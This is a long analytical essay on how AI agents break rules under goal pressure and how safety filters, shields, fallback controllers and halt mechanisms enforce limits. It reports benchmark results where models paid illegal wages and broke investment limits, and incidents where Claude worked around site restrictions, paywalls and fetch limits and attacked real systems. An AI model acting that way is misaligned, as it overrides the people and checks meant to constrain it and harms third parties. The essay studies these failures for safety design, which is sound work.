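| Model | Investment limit, periods 11–20 | Investment limit, periods 21–30 | Minimum wage, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100 | 96.7 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20 | 45 | 0 |
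| o3-mini | 100 | 93.3 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90 | 76.7 | 70 |
| Qwen3-Max | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 66.7 |

The wage figures for periods 11 to 20 are missing because they were all zero. The cost target had already become tougher once by then, but it fell below the legal wage only in the final stage. The agents therefore began paying illegal wages only when they could no longer meet the target lawfully, not when it first became tougher.

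The agents could always act lawfully by paying 2,320 yuan and missing the target, and three models did. But two of the three, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, broke the investment limit in at least 90% of their trades when they could not reach the target lawfully. A model that keeps one rule under pressure may break another, so complying on wages is weak evidence of how it will treat a fund's investors. In a third setting, raising the target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

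Tests of single decisions would have missed much of this. GPT-5.4 broke the limit 2% of the time when EconSafeBench gave it a return target and one investment decision to make. In the longer runs, most models went from perfect compliance to almost none within one stage. The change was abrupt partly because the targets rose in steps, but companies also set quarterly and annual targets in steps. A supervisor who waits for a gradual rise in violations may notice the problem only after the damage is done.

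The single-decision tests also compared how models behaved when they had only a target to meet and when a user explicitly asked them to break the rule. All eight models refused every explicit request to break the investment limit, but two of them broke it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. The minimum wage results showed the opposite pattern. Models broke that rule in 44% to 100% of the actions they took when a user asked them to, and in 0% to 25% when they had only a target. Refusing improper requests and keeping to a rule while pursuing a target seem to be separate skills, and neither reliably predicts the other.

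Ling and colleagues leave cases in which the agent takes no action out of their scoring, although stopping may be the best thing an agent can do when its task is blocked. When users asked GLM-5 to set an illegal wage, it took no action 71% of the time. Its violation rate was 57% of the cases in which it acted, and would be 17% of all cases if doing nothing counted as compliance. But an agent that does nothing may have failed at the task, and its inaction leaves the employer with nobody on the payroll.

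Real incidents follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes incidents involving the company's Claude models on real websites during tests and everyday work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, reached data that a site had placed behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own page-fetching tool.

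In these cases the agent's route to its goal was blocked, but it wasn't short of time. Claude had time to work out that a paid database required payment. It treated the obstacle as one more problem to solve, as developers train agents to do with a broken link or a missing file. According to Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training, which is meant to give models the right values and habits, is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

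Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, though some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The cases are valuable because nobody designed them as traps. But they can't be used to calculate how often Claude bypasses such limits, because a list of incidents leaves out any times it met a similar obstacle and stopped.

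### Are the tests fair?

The experiments face three objections, and they don't all deal with them equally well.

One limitation is that researchers build the scenarios to tempt the agent. This applies most to PropensityBench, where the safe tool is broken and a harmful one works. Sehwag and colleagues designed it this way to find out what a model would do if it had a dangerous ability, and they compare each model with its own behaviour without pressure. The design can show that pressure matters, but not how often an agent at work will face such a choice, so the 79% figure is not a forecast.

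EconSafeBench answers the objection better. Its control has the same job, tools and opportunity to cheat, and violations there stayed at zero. Many of its single decisions also leave the agent an easy lawful choice. In one, a company that has missed its profit targets wants to hire 20 content reviewers within ten days, and a draft plan offers them 2,180 yuan a month during probation, which is below the legal minimum. Qwen2.5-7B, which had the worst overall record of the eight models, raised the pay to exactly that minimum.

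Another objection is that models may notice they are being tested. Suspecting a test might make a model behave better than usual, or break rules freely because nothing real is at stake. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes in their tasks exist only as text, and argue that their results are a lower bound on the danger in real deployment. That doesn't follow, because a model may break a rule in an emergency it thinks is fictional but keep it with a real patient. Sehwag and colleagues include awareness of being evaluated among their six kinds of pressure, so they can study its influence, but it may still affect their results for the other five.

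The control version in EconSafeBench is as artificial as the other version, but agents broke the rules only when the target was impossible. Suspicion that they were being tested therefore can't explain the difference alone, unless the impossible target is what made them suspicious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides better evidence. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. To test whether this false belief explained the attacks, Anthropic edited a transcript to give stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still attacked.

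So models don't always behave better when they believe a situation is real than when they believe it is simulated. But the exercise was unusual, because the models were told to carry out a cyberattack, ran without their normal safeguards, and in some cases tried to stop the task. It also tested the effect of the models' beliefs about what was real, and didn't compare high and low pressure.

The remaining objection is that a sensible person would break some of these rules too. In one of Jiang and Tang's medical scenarios, an isolated patient is getting worse, and the agent overrides a hardware lock because it considers saving a life more important than an administrative restriction. Many doctors would agree. In the low-pressure example used for comparison, a parent asks for antibiotics for a child with a fever and a sore throat, and the agent can refer the family to a clinic at little risk.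 The two cases differ in their stakes as well as in the urgency of their language, and the same action might be wrong in one and right in the other.

Medical scenarios make up only 5% of Jiang and Tang's tasks, so they can't account for much of the average result. But the scoring treats every broken rule alike, whether the rule protects a patient or forbids a traveller to fly. Ling and colleagues avoid most of this problem by taking their limits from laws and regulations, such as China's labour law and the European Union's rules for investment funds. Hardly anyone would defend paying staff less than the legal minimum to meet a cost target. Using the harmful tools in PropensityBench, which come with explicit warnings, is also hard to excuse.

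An agent must be able to make exceptions to help the isolated patient, but if it decides for itself when an exception is justified, it may also book the flight to Tokyo. A designer can reduce the problem by writing down the exceptions in advance or giving the agent someone to ask, though asking works only if that person can answer in time.

### Does more thinking help?

More thinking should help an agent that hasn't yet worked out what a rule requires. *SafeMind* describes an agent that looks up relevant hazards and checks its work at three points: when it interprets the task, when it has a plan, and before each action. Its average safety rate was significantly higher than that of the best rival, and it completed about as many tasks. The agent also had a library of safety knowledge, so the gain may come as much from better information as from more computation.

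The results are less encouraging for agents that already know the rule. Jiang and Tang had two models criticize their own plans for possible violations before acting. Under high pressure, compliance went from 54.5% to 52.9% for GPT-4o and from 32.8% to 33.4% for Qwen3-32B. The models' excuses became slightly more elaborate, with justification scores rising from 4.6 to 4.8 for GPT-4o and from 3.2 to 3.8 for Qwen3-32B. Because the changes in compliance are tiny and go in opposite directions, it is safer to conclude that reflection made no clear difference than to conclude, as Jiang and Tang do, that it improves the excuse without correcting the violation.

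GPT-4o assigned the justification scores, including those for its own reasoning, and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.3% of a sample of 300 cases. The scores are therefore a reasonably accurate description of what the models wrote, but they don't show that the writing caused the violations. A model may already be inclined to book the flight and then produce reasons for doing so. A weaker model with the same inclination would write a clumsier defence and get a lower score.

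GPT-4o is also an older model that answers without extended reasoning, so its results are weak evidence about models trained to reason at length. PropensityBench tested several such models, including o3, which chose the harmful tool least often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose it most often. Because both models reason at length before acting, long reasoning alone can't explain the difference between them. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general ability had little to do with its tendency to choose harmful tools.

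Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the two alignment problems behind the hacking incidents. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that a pattern of internal activity labelled "desperation", which the company found in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose under pressure and made cheating more likely. If that is right, part of the problem may lie outside the model's written reasoning, and a prompt asking the model to reflect might not correct it.

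In metareasoning, more thinking is worthwhile only if it might improve the agent's choice. Searching the sanctions list might do so, and so might looking for another lawful way to get the supplies. Once the agent knows that the supplier is on the list and no alternative exists, reconsidering the decision can only confirm the right answer or replace it with a wrong one. The agent in the Tokyo case likewise had enough information to refuse when it gave up on the trains, but it then argued for flying.

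A separate check on the finished plan doesn't depend on the planner accepting its own conclusion. In a preliminary test by Jiang and Tang, a verifier compared each plan with the rules before the agent carried it out, but this improved results by only 3.2%.

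## How can limits be enforced when there is no time to deliberate?

A designer can enforce limits on a fast-moving agent by moving the safety check out of the agent's reasoning and into a separate component simple enough to run in milliseconds. Just before each action, this component, called a safety filter, compares a few measured quantities with a hard constraint, such as a minimum distance, and replaces the action if it would break the constraint. This is a much narrower job than that of Jiang and Tang's verifier, which had to check a whole plan against many rules. Urgent language in the prompt can't weaken the check, because the filter doesn't take the prompt as input. But the filter works only if its model of the world is accurate and a safe action is still available.

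### Why a slower check must intervene earlier

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It stops in 4 seconds at an average speed of 10 metres per second, so it needs 40 metres. If the brakes respond only after a delay, the car covers another 20 metres for each second of delay. In general, the distance it needs is

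*v*²/(2*b*) + *vT*

where *v* is the speed, *b* is the braking rate and *T* is the delay.

| Who or what makes the check | Delay (seconds) | Distance needed to stop (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal filter | 0 | 40 |
| A fast filter | 0.2 | 44 |
| A driver facing an obvious hazard | 1.5 | 70 |
| A slow filter | 2 | 80 |
| A driver surprised at night | 3 | 100 |
| A language model that reasons first | 19 | 420 |

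The drivers' reaction times come from an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, in a report that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The last row uses the time GPT-6.1-sol took per response in Pan and colleagues' games.

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 60 metres ahead. The fast filter can let the car continue for another 16 metres, or 0.8 seconds, in case the pedestrian steps back. With the slow filter, the car can no longer stop in time. To be safe, the slow filter would have to brake for anything that might enter the road within 80 metres, so it would brake unnecessarily much more often.

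The delay includes everything that happens between a change in the world and the response of the brakes. A filter may take only a millisecond to compute an answer, but if it gets a new camera image only twice a second, its information may be half a second old, which adds 10 metres to the stopping distance. Driving more slowly, at 10 metres per second, cuts the stopping distance of the car with the slow filter from 80 metres to 30.

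### Fallback controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. The AI-based controller normally runs the machine, and a verified fallback takes over if a monitor detects danger.

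The switching rule has to look ahead, because the fallback must still be able to stop the car after the main controller's next action. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, during which the car travels 4 metres, and the fallback needs 44 metres to stop the car. At 49 metres from an obstacle, the main controller can keep control, since the car will still have 45 metres at the next check. At 47 metres, the fallback could still stop the car, but it must take over immediately because only 43 metres would be left at the next check.

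With this design, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch. They don't have to understand why the main controller issues a command to accelerate. But they must also ensure that a single fault can't disable both the monitor and the main controller. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens may hide an obstacle from both.

They also need a rule for handing control back. If the main controller regains control as soon as the car has 45 metres to spare, it may accelerate and trigger another switch a moment later. A wider margin prevents this, but the car spends longer under a controller that may only be able to stop it.

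### Shields

Unlike a fallback controller, which takes over the whole task, a shield can replace a single action and leave the rest to the agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to build a shield. The designer writes the safety rule in a formal language and supplies a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. The model leaves out anything that doesn't affect safety, so a warehouse robot's model might include its position but not the contents of its parcels.

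Before the agent starts work, a program calculates the risk of every action in every state:

risk of action *a* in state *s* = sum over all next states *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × lowest achievable chance of breaking the rule from *s*′

Suppose a robot is near the edge of a loading dock. If it turns, it has a 10% chance of sliding to the very edge, where it has a 30% chance of falling even if it then acts as safely as possible. Otherwise it reaches open floor and can avoid falling. The risk of turning is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If going straight has a 50% chance of taking the robot to the very edge, the risk of going straight is 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. A shield with a limit of 5% allows the turn and blocks going straight.

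During operation, the shield only has to look up these numbers, much as ACAS X looks up its decisions. It can give the agent a list of permitted actions, or wait for the agent to propose an action and replace it if necessary. The designer chooses the replacement, which might be braking or the action with the lowest risk. When Pranger and Könighofer's shield lists permitted actions and every action exceeds the limit, it allows only the least risky one. This is sensible, but the robot can still fall if it starts in a bad enough position.

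Other agents complicate the calculation because their behaviour may be hard to predict. The designer can treat them as opponents who always make the most dangerous move. The resulting guarantee holds whatever they do, but a robot designed this way may hardly move when people are nearby, because it must allow for any of them stepping into its path.

### Control barrier functions

A table is less convenient for quantities that change smoothly, such as speed and distance. Engineers often use a control barrier function instead. It is a formula for a safety margin, *h*, that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter allows an action only if

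rate of change of *h* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If it starts above zero, it stays above zero.

For the car, *h* can be the distance to a stationary obstacle minus the 40 metres needed to stop, ignoring delay. This stopping distance falls as the car slows. The table shows what the filter allows at 20 metres per second if *α* is 0.5 per second.

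| Distance to obstacle (metres) | Margin *h* (metres) | Fastest the margin may shrink (metres per second) | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80 | 40 | Accelerating by up to 5 metres per second every second |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | Keeping the same speed or slowing down |
| 60 | 20 | 10 | Braking at half strength or harder |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Full braking only |

The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the agent proposed. At 60 metres, if the agent proposes to keep its speed, the car brakes at half strength. A Simplex monitor would not intervene at that distance, and would then brake fully at the last safe moment. The barrier function intervenes gradually but starts earlier. If *α* were 1, the agent could keep its speed until 60 metres but would have to brake harder afterwards.

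All of this takes a few arithmetic operations. Finding a suitable formula for *h* beforehand is difficult, because the designer has to prove that some available action always satisfies the inequality. The proof is easy for the car, since full braking keeps *h* constant, but much harder for a walking robot that might fall over if it stopped suddenly.

### Allowing a small amount of risk

A shield that forbids every risky action may leave an agent with almost no actions to choose from, so designers often set a small acceptable probability of failure. However, applying that probability to each action separately doesn't limit the total risk. If an agent takes ten actions that each carry an independent 5% risk of failure, it has about a 40% chance of at least one failure.

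A shield could try to limit the total risk instead, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that this creates a different problem. In their example, a random event sends the agent to one of two equally likely places. In each place, the agent can choose a safe action or one that always leads to disaster. The limit on the total chance of disaster is 50%, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

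An agent that would take the dangerous action at only one of the two places has a 50% chance of disaster, which meets the limit, while an agent that would take it at both is certain to end in disaster. When an agent proposes the action at the first place, the shield has no information about what that agent would have done at the second. If the shield always blocks the action at the first place, it interferes with the acceptable agent that would take it only there. If it allows the action at the first place, it must block it at the second, which interferes with the acceptable agent that would take it only at the second.

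For any risk limit strictly between 0% and 100%, there is an environment in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with at least one acceptable agent. The designer therefore has to decide which risks to allow within the limit. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then use records of the agent's behaviour to add choices, but only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit.

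They tested this method on simulated tasks, including drone deliveries with obstacles and other drones. The table shows the results for an agent that pursued its reward without regard to safety, when the limit on its chance of reaching a forbidden state was set at 20%.

| Shield | Chance of reaching a forbidden state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
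| Earlier method that judges each action separately | 24.0% | 100% |
| New method, built while the agent works | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New method, built from earlier records | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The new shields allowed far more actions than the strictest one and stayed within the limit. The earlier method did much worse in a power-management task with a limit of 1%, where it let the agent reach a forbidden state 47.9% of the time. It was adequate for a more cautious drone, where it allowed every action and the chance of failure was only 1.4%.

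These checks are fast enough for many machines. In the slowest test, Heck and colleagues' program handled about 700 queries per second on one processor core, or one every 1.4 milliseconds. The car in the braking example would travel about 3 centimetres in that time.

The shield that learns while the agent works changes its permissions only between attempts at the task. Heck and colleagues prove that updating it after every step can break the guarantee. In the example with two places, a shield updated that way could allow the dangerous action after the agent arrived, whichever place it had reached, and disaster would then be certain.

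### What happens when conditions change?

A safety guarantee holds only while the model behind it is accurate. If ice halves the car's braking rate to 2.5 metres per second every second, the car needs 80 metres to stop instead of 40. At 60 metres from the obstacle, the barrier function still gives a margin of 20 metres, although the car can no longer avoid a collision by braking. The designer could assume icy roads all year, but the car would then keep an unnecessarily large distance in summer.

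The model may also contain the wrong objects. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle, predicts a clear path and notices the mistake too late to stop. A filter that uses the same prediction would approve the path. In Tempe, the car's software repeatedly discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so even a perfect rule about distances to predicted paths would have relied on bad predictions. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report when it is uncertain or when conditions fall outside those it was built for. The filter can then slow the machine down instead of treating the software's output as accurate.

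A system can also try to repair its model during operation. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and stay off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, it can't satisfy both rules.

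The repair has several steps:

1. A checker detects that an assumption has failed and pauses normal operation.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption to fit what has happened.
3. Another program tests whether the shield can still meet all its rules.
4. If it can't, the learning program weakens a rule and the test runs again.
5. The system builds a new shield from the repaired assumptions and rules.

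The repaired rule for the mine requires the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. Agents with the adaptive shield followed the repaired rules in every test, whereas agents with fixed shields never did. A fixed controller given the repaired rules from the start also complied every time, but its average penalty for things like energy use and high water was 1,018 points, compared with 765 for the agents with the adaptive shield.

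The second test used the submarine game Seaquest. The original shield was designed for a submarine that used one unit of oxygen per step, but during the test the submarine began using two. Agents with fixed shields based on the old rate kept enough oxygen in at most 1% of games. Agents with the adaptive shield kept enough in every game and scored 59 on average, compared with 76 for agents whose shield had the new rate from the start. Agents trained by two other methods, without a shield, also kept enough oxygen in every game, but they scored only about 20 because they took so few risks.

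The perfect compliance scores can mislead, because repairing a shield can remove or weaken some of its original requirements. In Seaquest, the repair removed the goals of reaching divers at two depths. In the mine, flooding remains possible while methane is present. Weakening the flooding rule instead of the methane rule reflects a judgment that an explosion is worse than a flood, and the designer should make that judgment before an emergency.

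Repair also takes time, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that it could become a bottleneck when there are many rules or frequent repairs. A simulator can wait, but a real mine may keep filling with water, so it needs a fallback that works during the repair. The checker can never confirm that some assumptions have failed. For example, the extended mine model assumes that methane will keep clearing for long enough to pump out the water. However long the methane has lasted, it might still clear later, so the checker can only issue a warning.

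### Why social rules are harder to check than distances

A robot's filter can check "don't touch the stove" by measuring how far the robot's arm is from the stove, but there is no similar measurement for "don't escalate a conflict". In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) explain that someone has to turn such an instruction into criteria that a program can apply during a conversation, and that any list of criteria will leave out part of what the instruction means.

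One reason is that the effect of a sentence depends on the listener. "Take a deep breath" may calm one person in a clinic waiting room and sound dismissive to another who needs urgent help. The program can read the words but often can't observe what makes them harmful. With a car, the designer can at least state which measurements would show whether an action is harmful.

Harm may also build up gradually. A person using a mental-health assistant may reveal a little more distress in each message, with no single message alarming enough to trigger a response. A filter that checks each reply separately will miss this. The filter has to track the whole conversation, but there is no agreed equivalent of *h* for calculating how close a conversation is to causing harm.

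Developers therefore often use another language model as the checker. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a system in which an observer model reviews each proposed reply and can block it, request another or redirect the conversation. They adapted it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming students in schools. They acknowledge that it can't give absolute guarantees, since the observer may misjudge both the situation and the social norm. Even if a checker judges 99% of messages correctly, and its mistakes are independent, it will make at least one mistake in 63% of conversations with 100 messages. Each extra check also delays the reply.

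Some rules about social harm are partly measurable. A company could enforce the minimum wage in Ling and colleagues' tests with a simple filter on the payroll system, however persuasive the agent's reasons for paying less. The filter would not stop the agent from misleading employees about their rights, so the company would still need slower and less reliable checks on what the agent writes.

### When stopping is dangerous

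Many safety systems respond to uncertainty by stopping, which is safe only if the agent can reach a state where it can remain without causing harm. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that keeps going. A filter should therefore keep a safe stopping state within reach at all times, instead of looking for one after something has gone wrong.

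On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from Cruise's report.

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The software wrongly identified a collision with the side of the car |
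| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected and found the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The software responded to the wheel slip by gradually slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car came to its final stop |

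The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. According to Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, she was injured but survived.

Cruise had designed the manoeuvre to make the car safer by bringing it to a "minimal risk condition" away from moving traffic. Koopman points out that this industry term means a stable stopped position that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one with the lowest possible risk. Cruise also had several fallbacks for malfunctions. The car would pull over after a moderate fault and stop in its lane if its main driving system failed completely. The software pulled the car over when stopping in the lane would have been much better for the trapped pedestrian.

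Carrier Management reports that Exponent found three errors behind this choice. The software failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and was wrong about the car's own position. The car's body blocked much of its laser sensors' view of the area where the collision happened. The fallback therefore depended on information that became least reliable in the kind of emergency it was meant for.

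The crude check on wheel slip worked better. It detected that the car wasn't moving as it should, even though it didn't identify the pedestrian. Without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A similarly simple rule could have kept the car still after any collision with a person or an unidentified object. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

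Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In the Cruise collision, staff connected within five seconds, and one of them later described seeing the pedestrian on the hood and hearing the bumps. A ten-second pause would probably have given someone time to tell the car to stay where it was. A stationary car blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for doing this may have influenced the design. But a short obstruction here would have done far less harm than moving.

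Cruise commissioned the report, and parts of it are redacted. Koopman advises readers to assume it presents the company as favourably as possible. The timeline is still credible, because the details that matter most here reflect badly on the company.

### Is it worth waiting for a person?

An agent can treat asking a person for help as a slow computation, and weigh the expected benefit against the cost of the delay. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an action is a mistake that would cost $1,000, and a supervisor would certainly catch it. Asking then has an expected benefit of $100. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to reply and each minute of delay costs $5, asking costs $50 and is worthwhile. If each minute costs $20, asking costs $200, and the agent does better on average by acting immediately.

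This calculation relies on the agent's own estimate that it has a 10% chance of being wrong. An overconfident agent that puts the chance at 1% won't ask even at $5 a minute. For actions that could kill someone or do other irreversible harm, the designer should require approval whatever the agent's estimate. The designer can then make delays less harmful by giving the agent somewhere safe to wait. A drone that can hover over an empty field has time to ask for help, at least until its battery runs low.

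A person may also need to interrupt an agent that hasn't asked for help. If the agent learns from experience, the interruptions may change what it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong (2016) imagine a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. Fetching is more valuable, but it rains half the time, and then a person switches the robot off and carries it in. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for fetching, 6 for sorting and nothing for an interrupted trip. Fetching then earns an average of only 5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even when it's dry. The person meant to protect the robot from rain but accidentally taught it to avoid its more valuable task. In other situations, an agent might learn to avoid the person who interrupts it.

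Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as if nobody will interrupt it. They prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, has this property under certain conditions. A Q-learning agent values each situation by the best action it could take there, rather than the action it took, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower the value it learns for the choice that led to the shutdown. A related method called Sarsa learns from the actions the agent takes and isn't safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so.

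These results concern how interruptions affect learning. They don't show that a language-model agent will cooperate if it reads about a planned shutdown and reasons about how to respond, and they don't make an interruption arrive any sooner.

### What can an agent do before a halt takes effect?

OpenAI states in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, that it can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that takes two actions per second could take 70 more actions in that time, and a hundred such agents working in parallel could take 7,000. That delay may be acceptable if the agents are writing files in an isolated test environment, but it would be far too long if they were sending payments or controlling vehicles.

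OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that carries out these orders. This control system covers the models running across the company's research infrastructure and stops their output if the control system itself fails. Stopping is a sensible default for a model in an isolated environment, because little else changes while the model is idle. An agent halfway through updating a hospital's records would need a more careful default, such as restoring the last complete version.

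The 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic system decides to intervene. According to TechSpot, OpenAI was aiming in August 2026 to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could rule out a breach within another 30. If both steps took the full 30 minutes, an agent taking two actions per second could take 7,270 actions before its output stopped, and a faster halt would prevent at most 70 of them.

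Automatic decisions can remove much of this delay. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its models without internet access and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This condition is relatively easy to check because it concerns a network connection, not the model's intentions. Recognizing that a model is subtly sabotaging research takes much more judgment, and a person may have to decide.

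A designer can give people time to decide whether to stop an irreversible action by adding a waiting period before it. If a request to delete a database waits for one minute, someone who orders a halt as soon as the request appears can still prevent the deletion, provided the halt also cancels waiting requests. If people need an hour to notice and assess the problem, the waiting period has to be longer than an hour. A company can usually wait that long to delete a database, but a car 44 metres from an obstacle has to brake at once.

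## Do limits on reasoning make advanced AI safer or more dangerous?

Limits on reasoning make some failures of advanced AI less likely and others more likely. A system with little computing power may never find a harmful plan that a stronger one would find, or it may lose track of a wrong goal before achieving it. But it is worse at foreseeing the harm its actions will do and at judging whether a change to its own program is wise. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of safe AI should include such limits from the start.

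### The dispute over unlimited computing power

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) approached it by first imagining agents with unlimited computing power. Nate Soares of MIRI explains why in *MIRI's Approach*. He chooses research problems by asking what people still couldn't solve if the task were much easier.

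Soares imagines a programmer who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write this program, even with that much computing power. If the goal were a high score in a game, the program could work like AIXI and take the actions with the highest expected score across all the environments it considers, without having to interpret its models of those environments. Diamond doesn't come with a score, so the program would have to identify the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still identify them after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles.

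The game-playing method also has a flaw that more computing power makes worse. If the program can reach the device that displays the score, the highest-scoring plan is probably to break into the device and change the number.

MIRI's favourite precedent for studying reasoning without computing limits is chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950, Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and the essay *unbounded analysis* points out that a machine did not beat the world champion until 47 years later. But Shannon, unlike Poe, knew what practical programs had to approximate. Exact specifications also make flaws easier to discuss. When critics objected that AIXI would seize control of its own reward, nobody could reply that they had meant something else, because AIXI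 had a complete mathematical definition.

Critics argued that this approach started in the wrong place, because extra computing power can create problems as well as remove them. An agent with more computing power can consider more explanations of what it sees and more ways of affecting the world, so a design that is safe at one level of power may be unsafe at a higher one. In their view, a safety theorem should therefore take the agent's speed and memory into account. For example, it might show that an agent becomes more cautious as its computing power grows, until people have given it more guidance. Critics also expected the first very capable systems to be collections of specialised techniques that looked nothing like AIXI. In *All of So8res's Comments + Replies*, Soares (So8res) reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also doubted that this research would be useful for alignment.

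MIRI's defenders answered that an agent can leave spare computing power unused, so having more of it can't make a problem harder. That is true if the designer knows which computations to leave out. But a program that searches for the highest-scoring plan uses whatever power it has. With more power, it may find a way to tamper with the score that it would have missed with less.

*Unbounded analysis* defends studying agents as if they had unlimited computing power, but acknowledges the method's pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes are harder to catch, and a researcher may accidentally remove the difficulty that made the problem worth studying. For example, an agent deciding whether to build a successor could simulate it exactly, but only if the agent were larger than the successor, so each generation would be weaker than the last. The essay also separates unlimited computing power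 from other unrealistic assumptions, such as an environment that waits for the agent to act. Assuming that the environment waits removes the whole problem for a real-time agent, because its observations never become stale and it never has to fall back on a default action.

Imagining unlimited computing power is a good way to check whether a goal is specified properly, but a poor way to check whether a real agent will pursue it safely. Russell and Subramanian's slow chess program was right in principle but still lost on time. Safety results for ideal agents can fail in the same way for limited ones, and self-modification is a clear example.

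### When a limited agent can change itself

In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that giving a perfectly rational agent the option to modify itself is harmless. Such an agent foresees what a changed version of itself would do and judges the outcome by its present goals, so it has no reason to adopt different ones. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, showed that this result no longer holds if the agent's choices are even slightly worse than optimal.

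Self-modification can matter even if an agent has no access to its own code. Tětek and colleagues also count indirect methods, such as manipulating the agent's operator or influencing the development of a later AI system.

At each step, the agent in this model chooses both an action and the policy (the rule for selecting actions) that it will use at the next step. It receives between 0 and 1 points per step and multiplies the value of future points by γ for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35 now, and a perfect score at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

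Suppose the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best possible total. Tětek and colleagues prove that at step *t*, its expected loss from then on may be as large as

ε/γ^(*t*−1)

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). The proof is short. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ^(*t*−1) × δ at the start, because the agent discounts it. The agent's error at the start is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε divided by γ^(*t*−1).

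The table shows this limit for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the maximum.

| Step | Largest possible loss from then on | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 11 | 0.29 | 3% |
| 21 | 0.82 | 8% |
| 31 | 2.36 | 24% |
| 41 | 6.77 | 68% |
| 45 | 10 | 100% |

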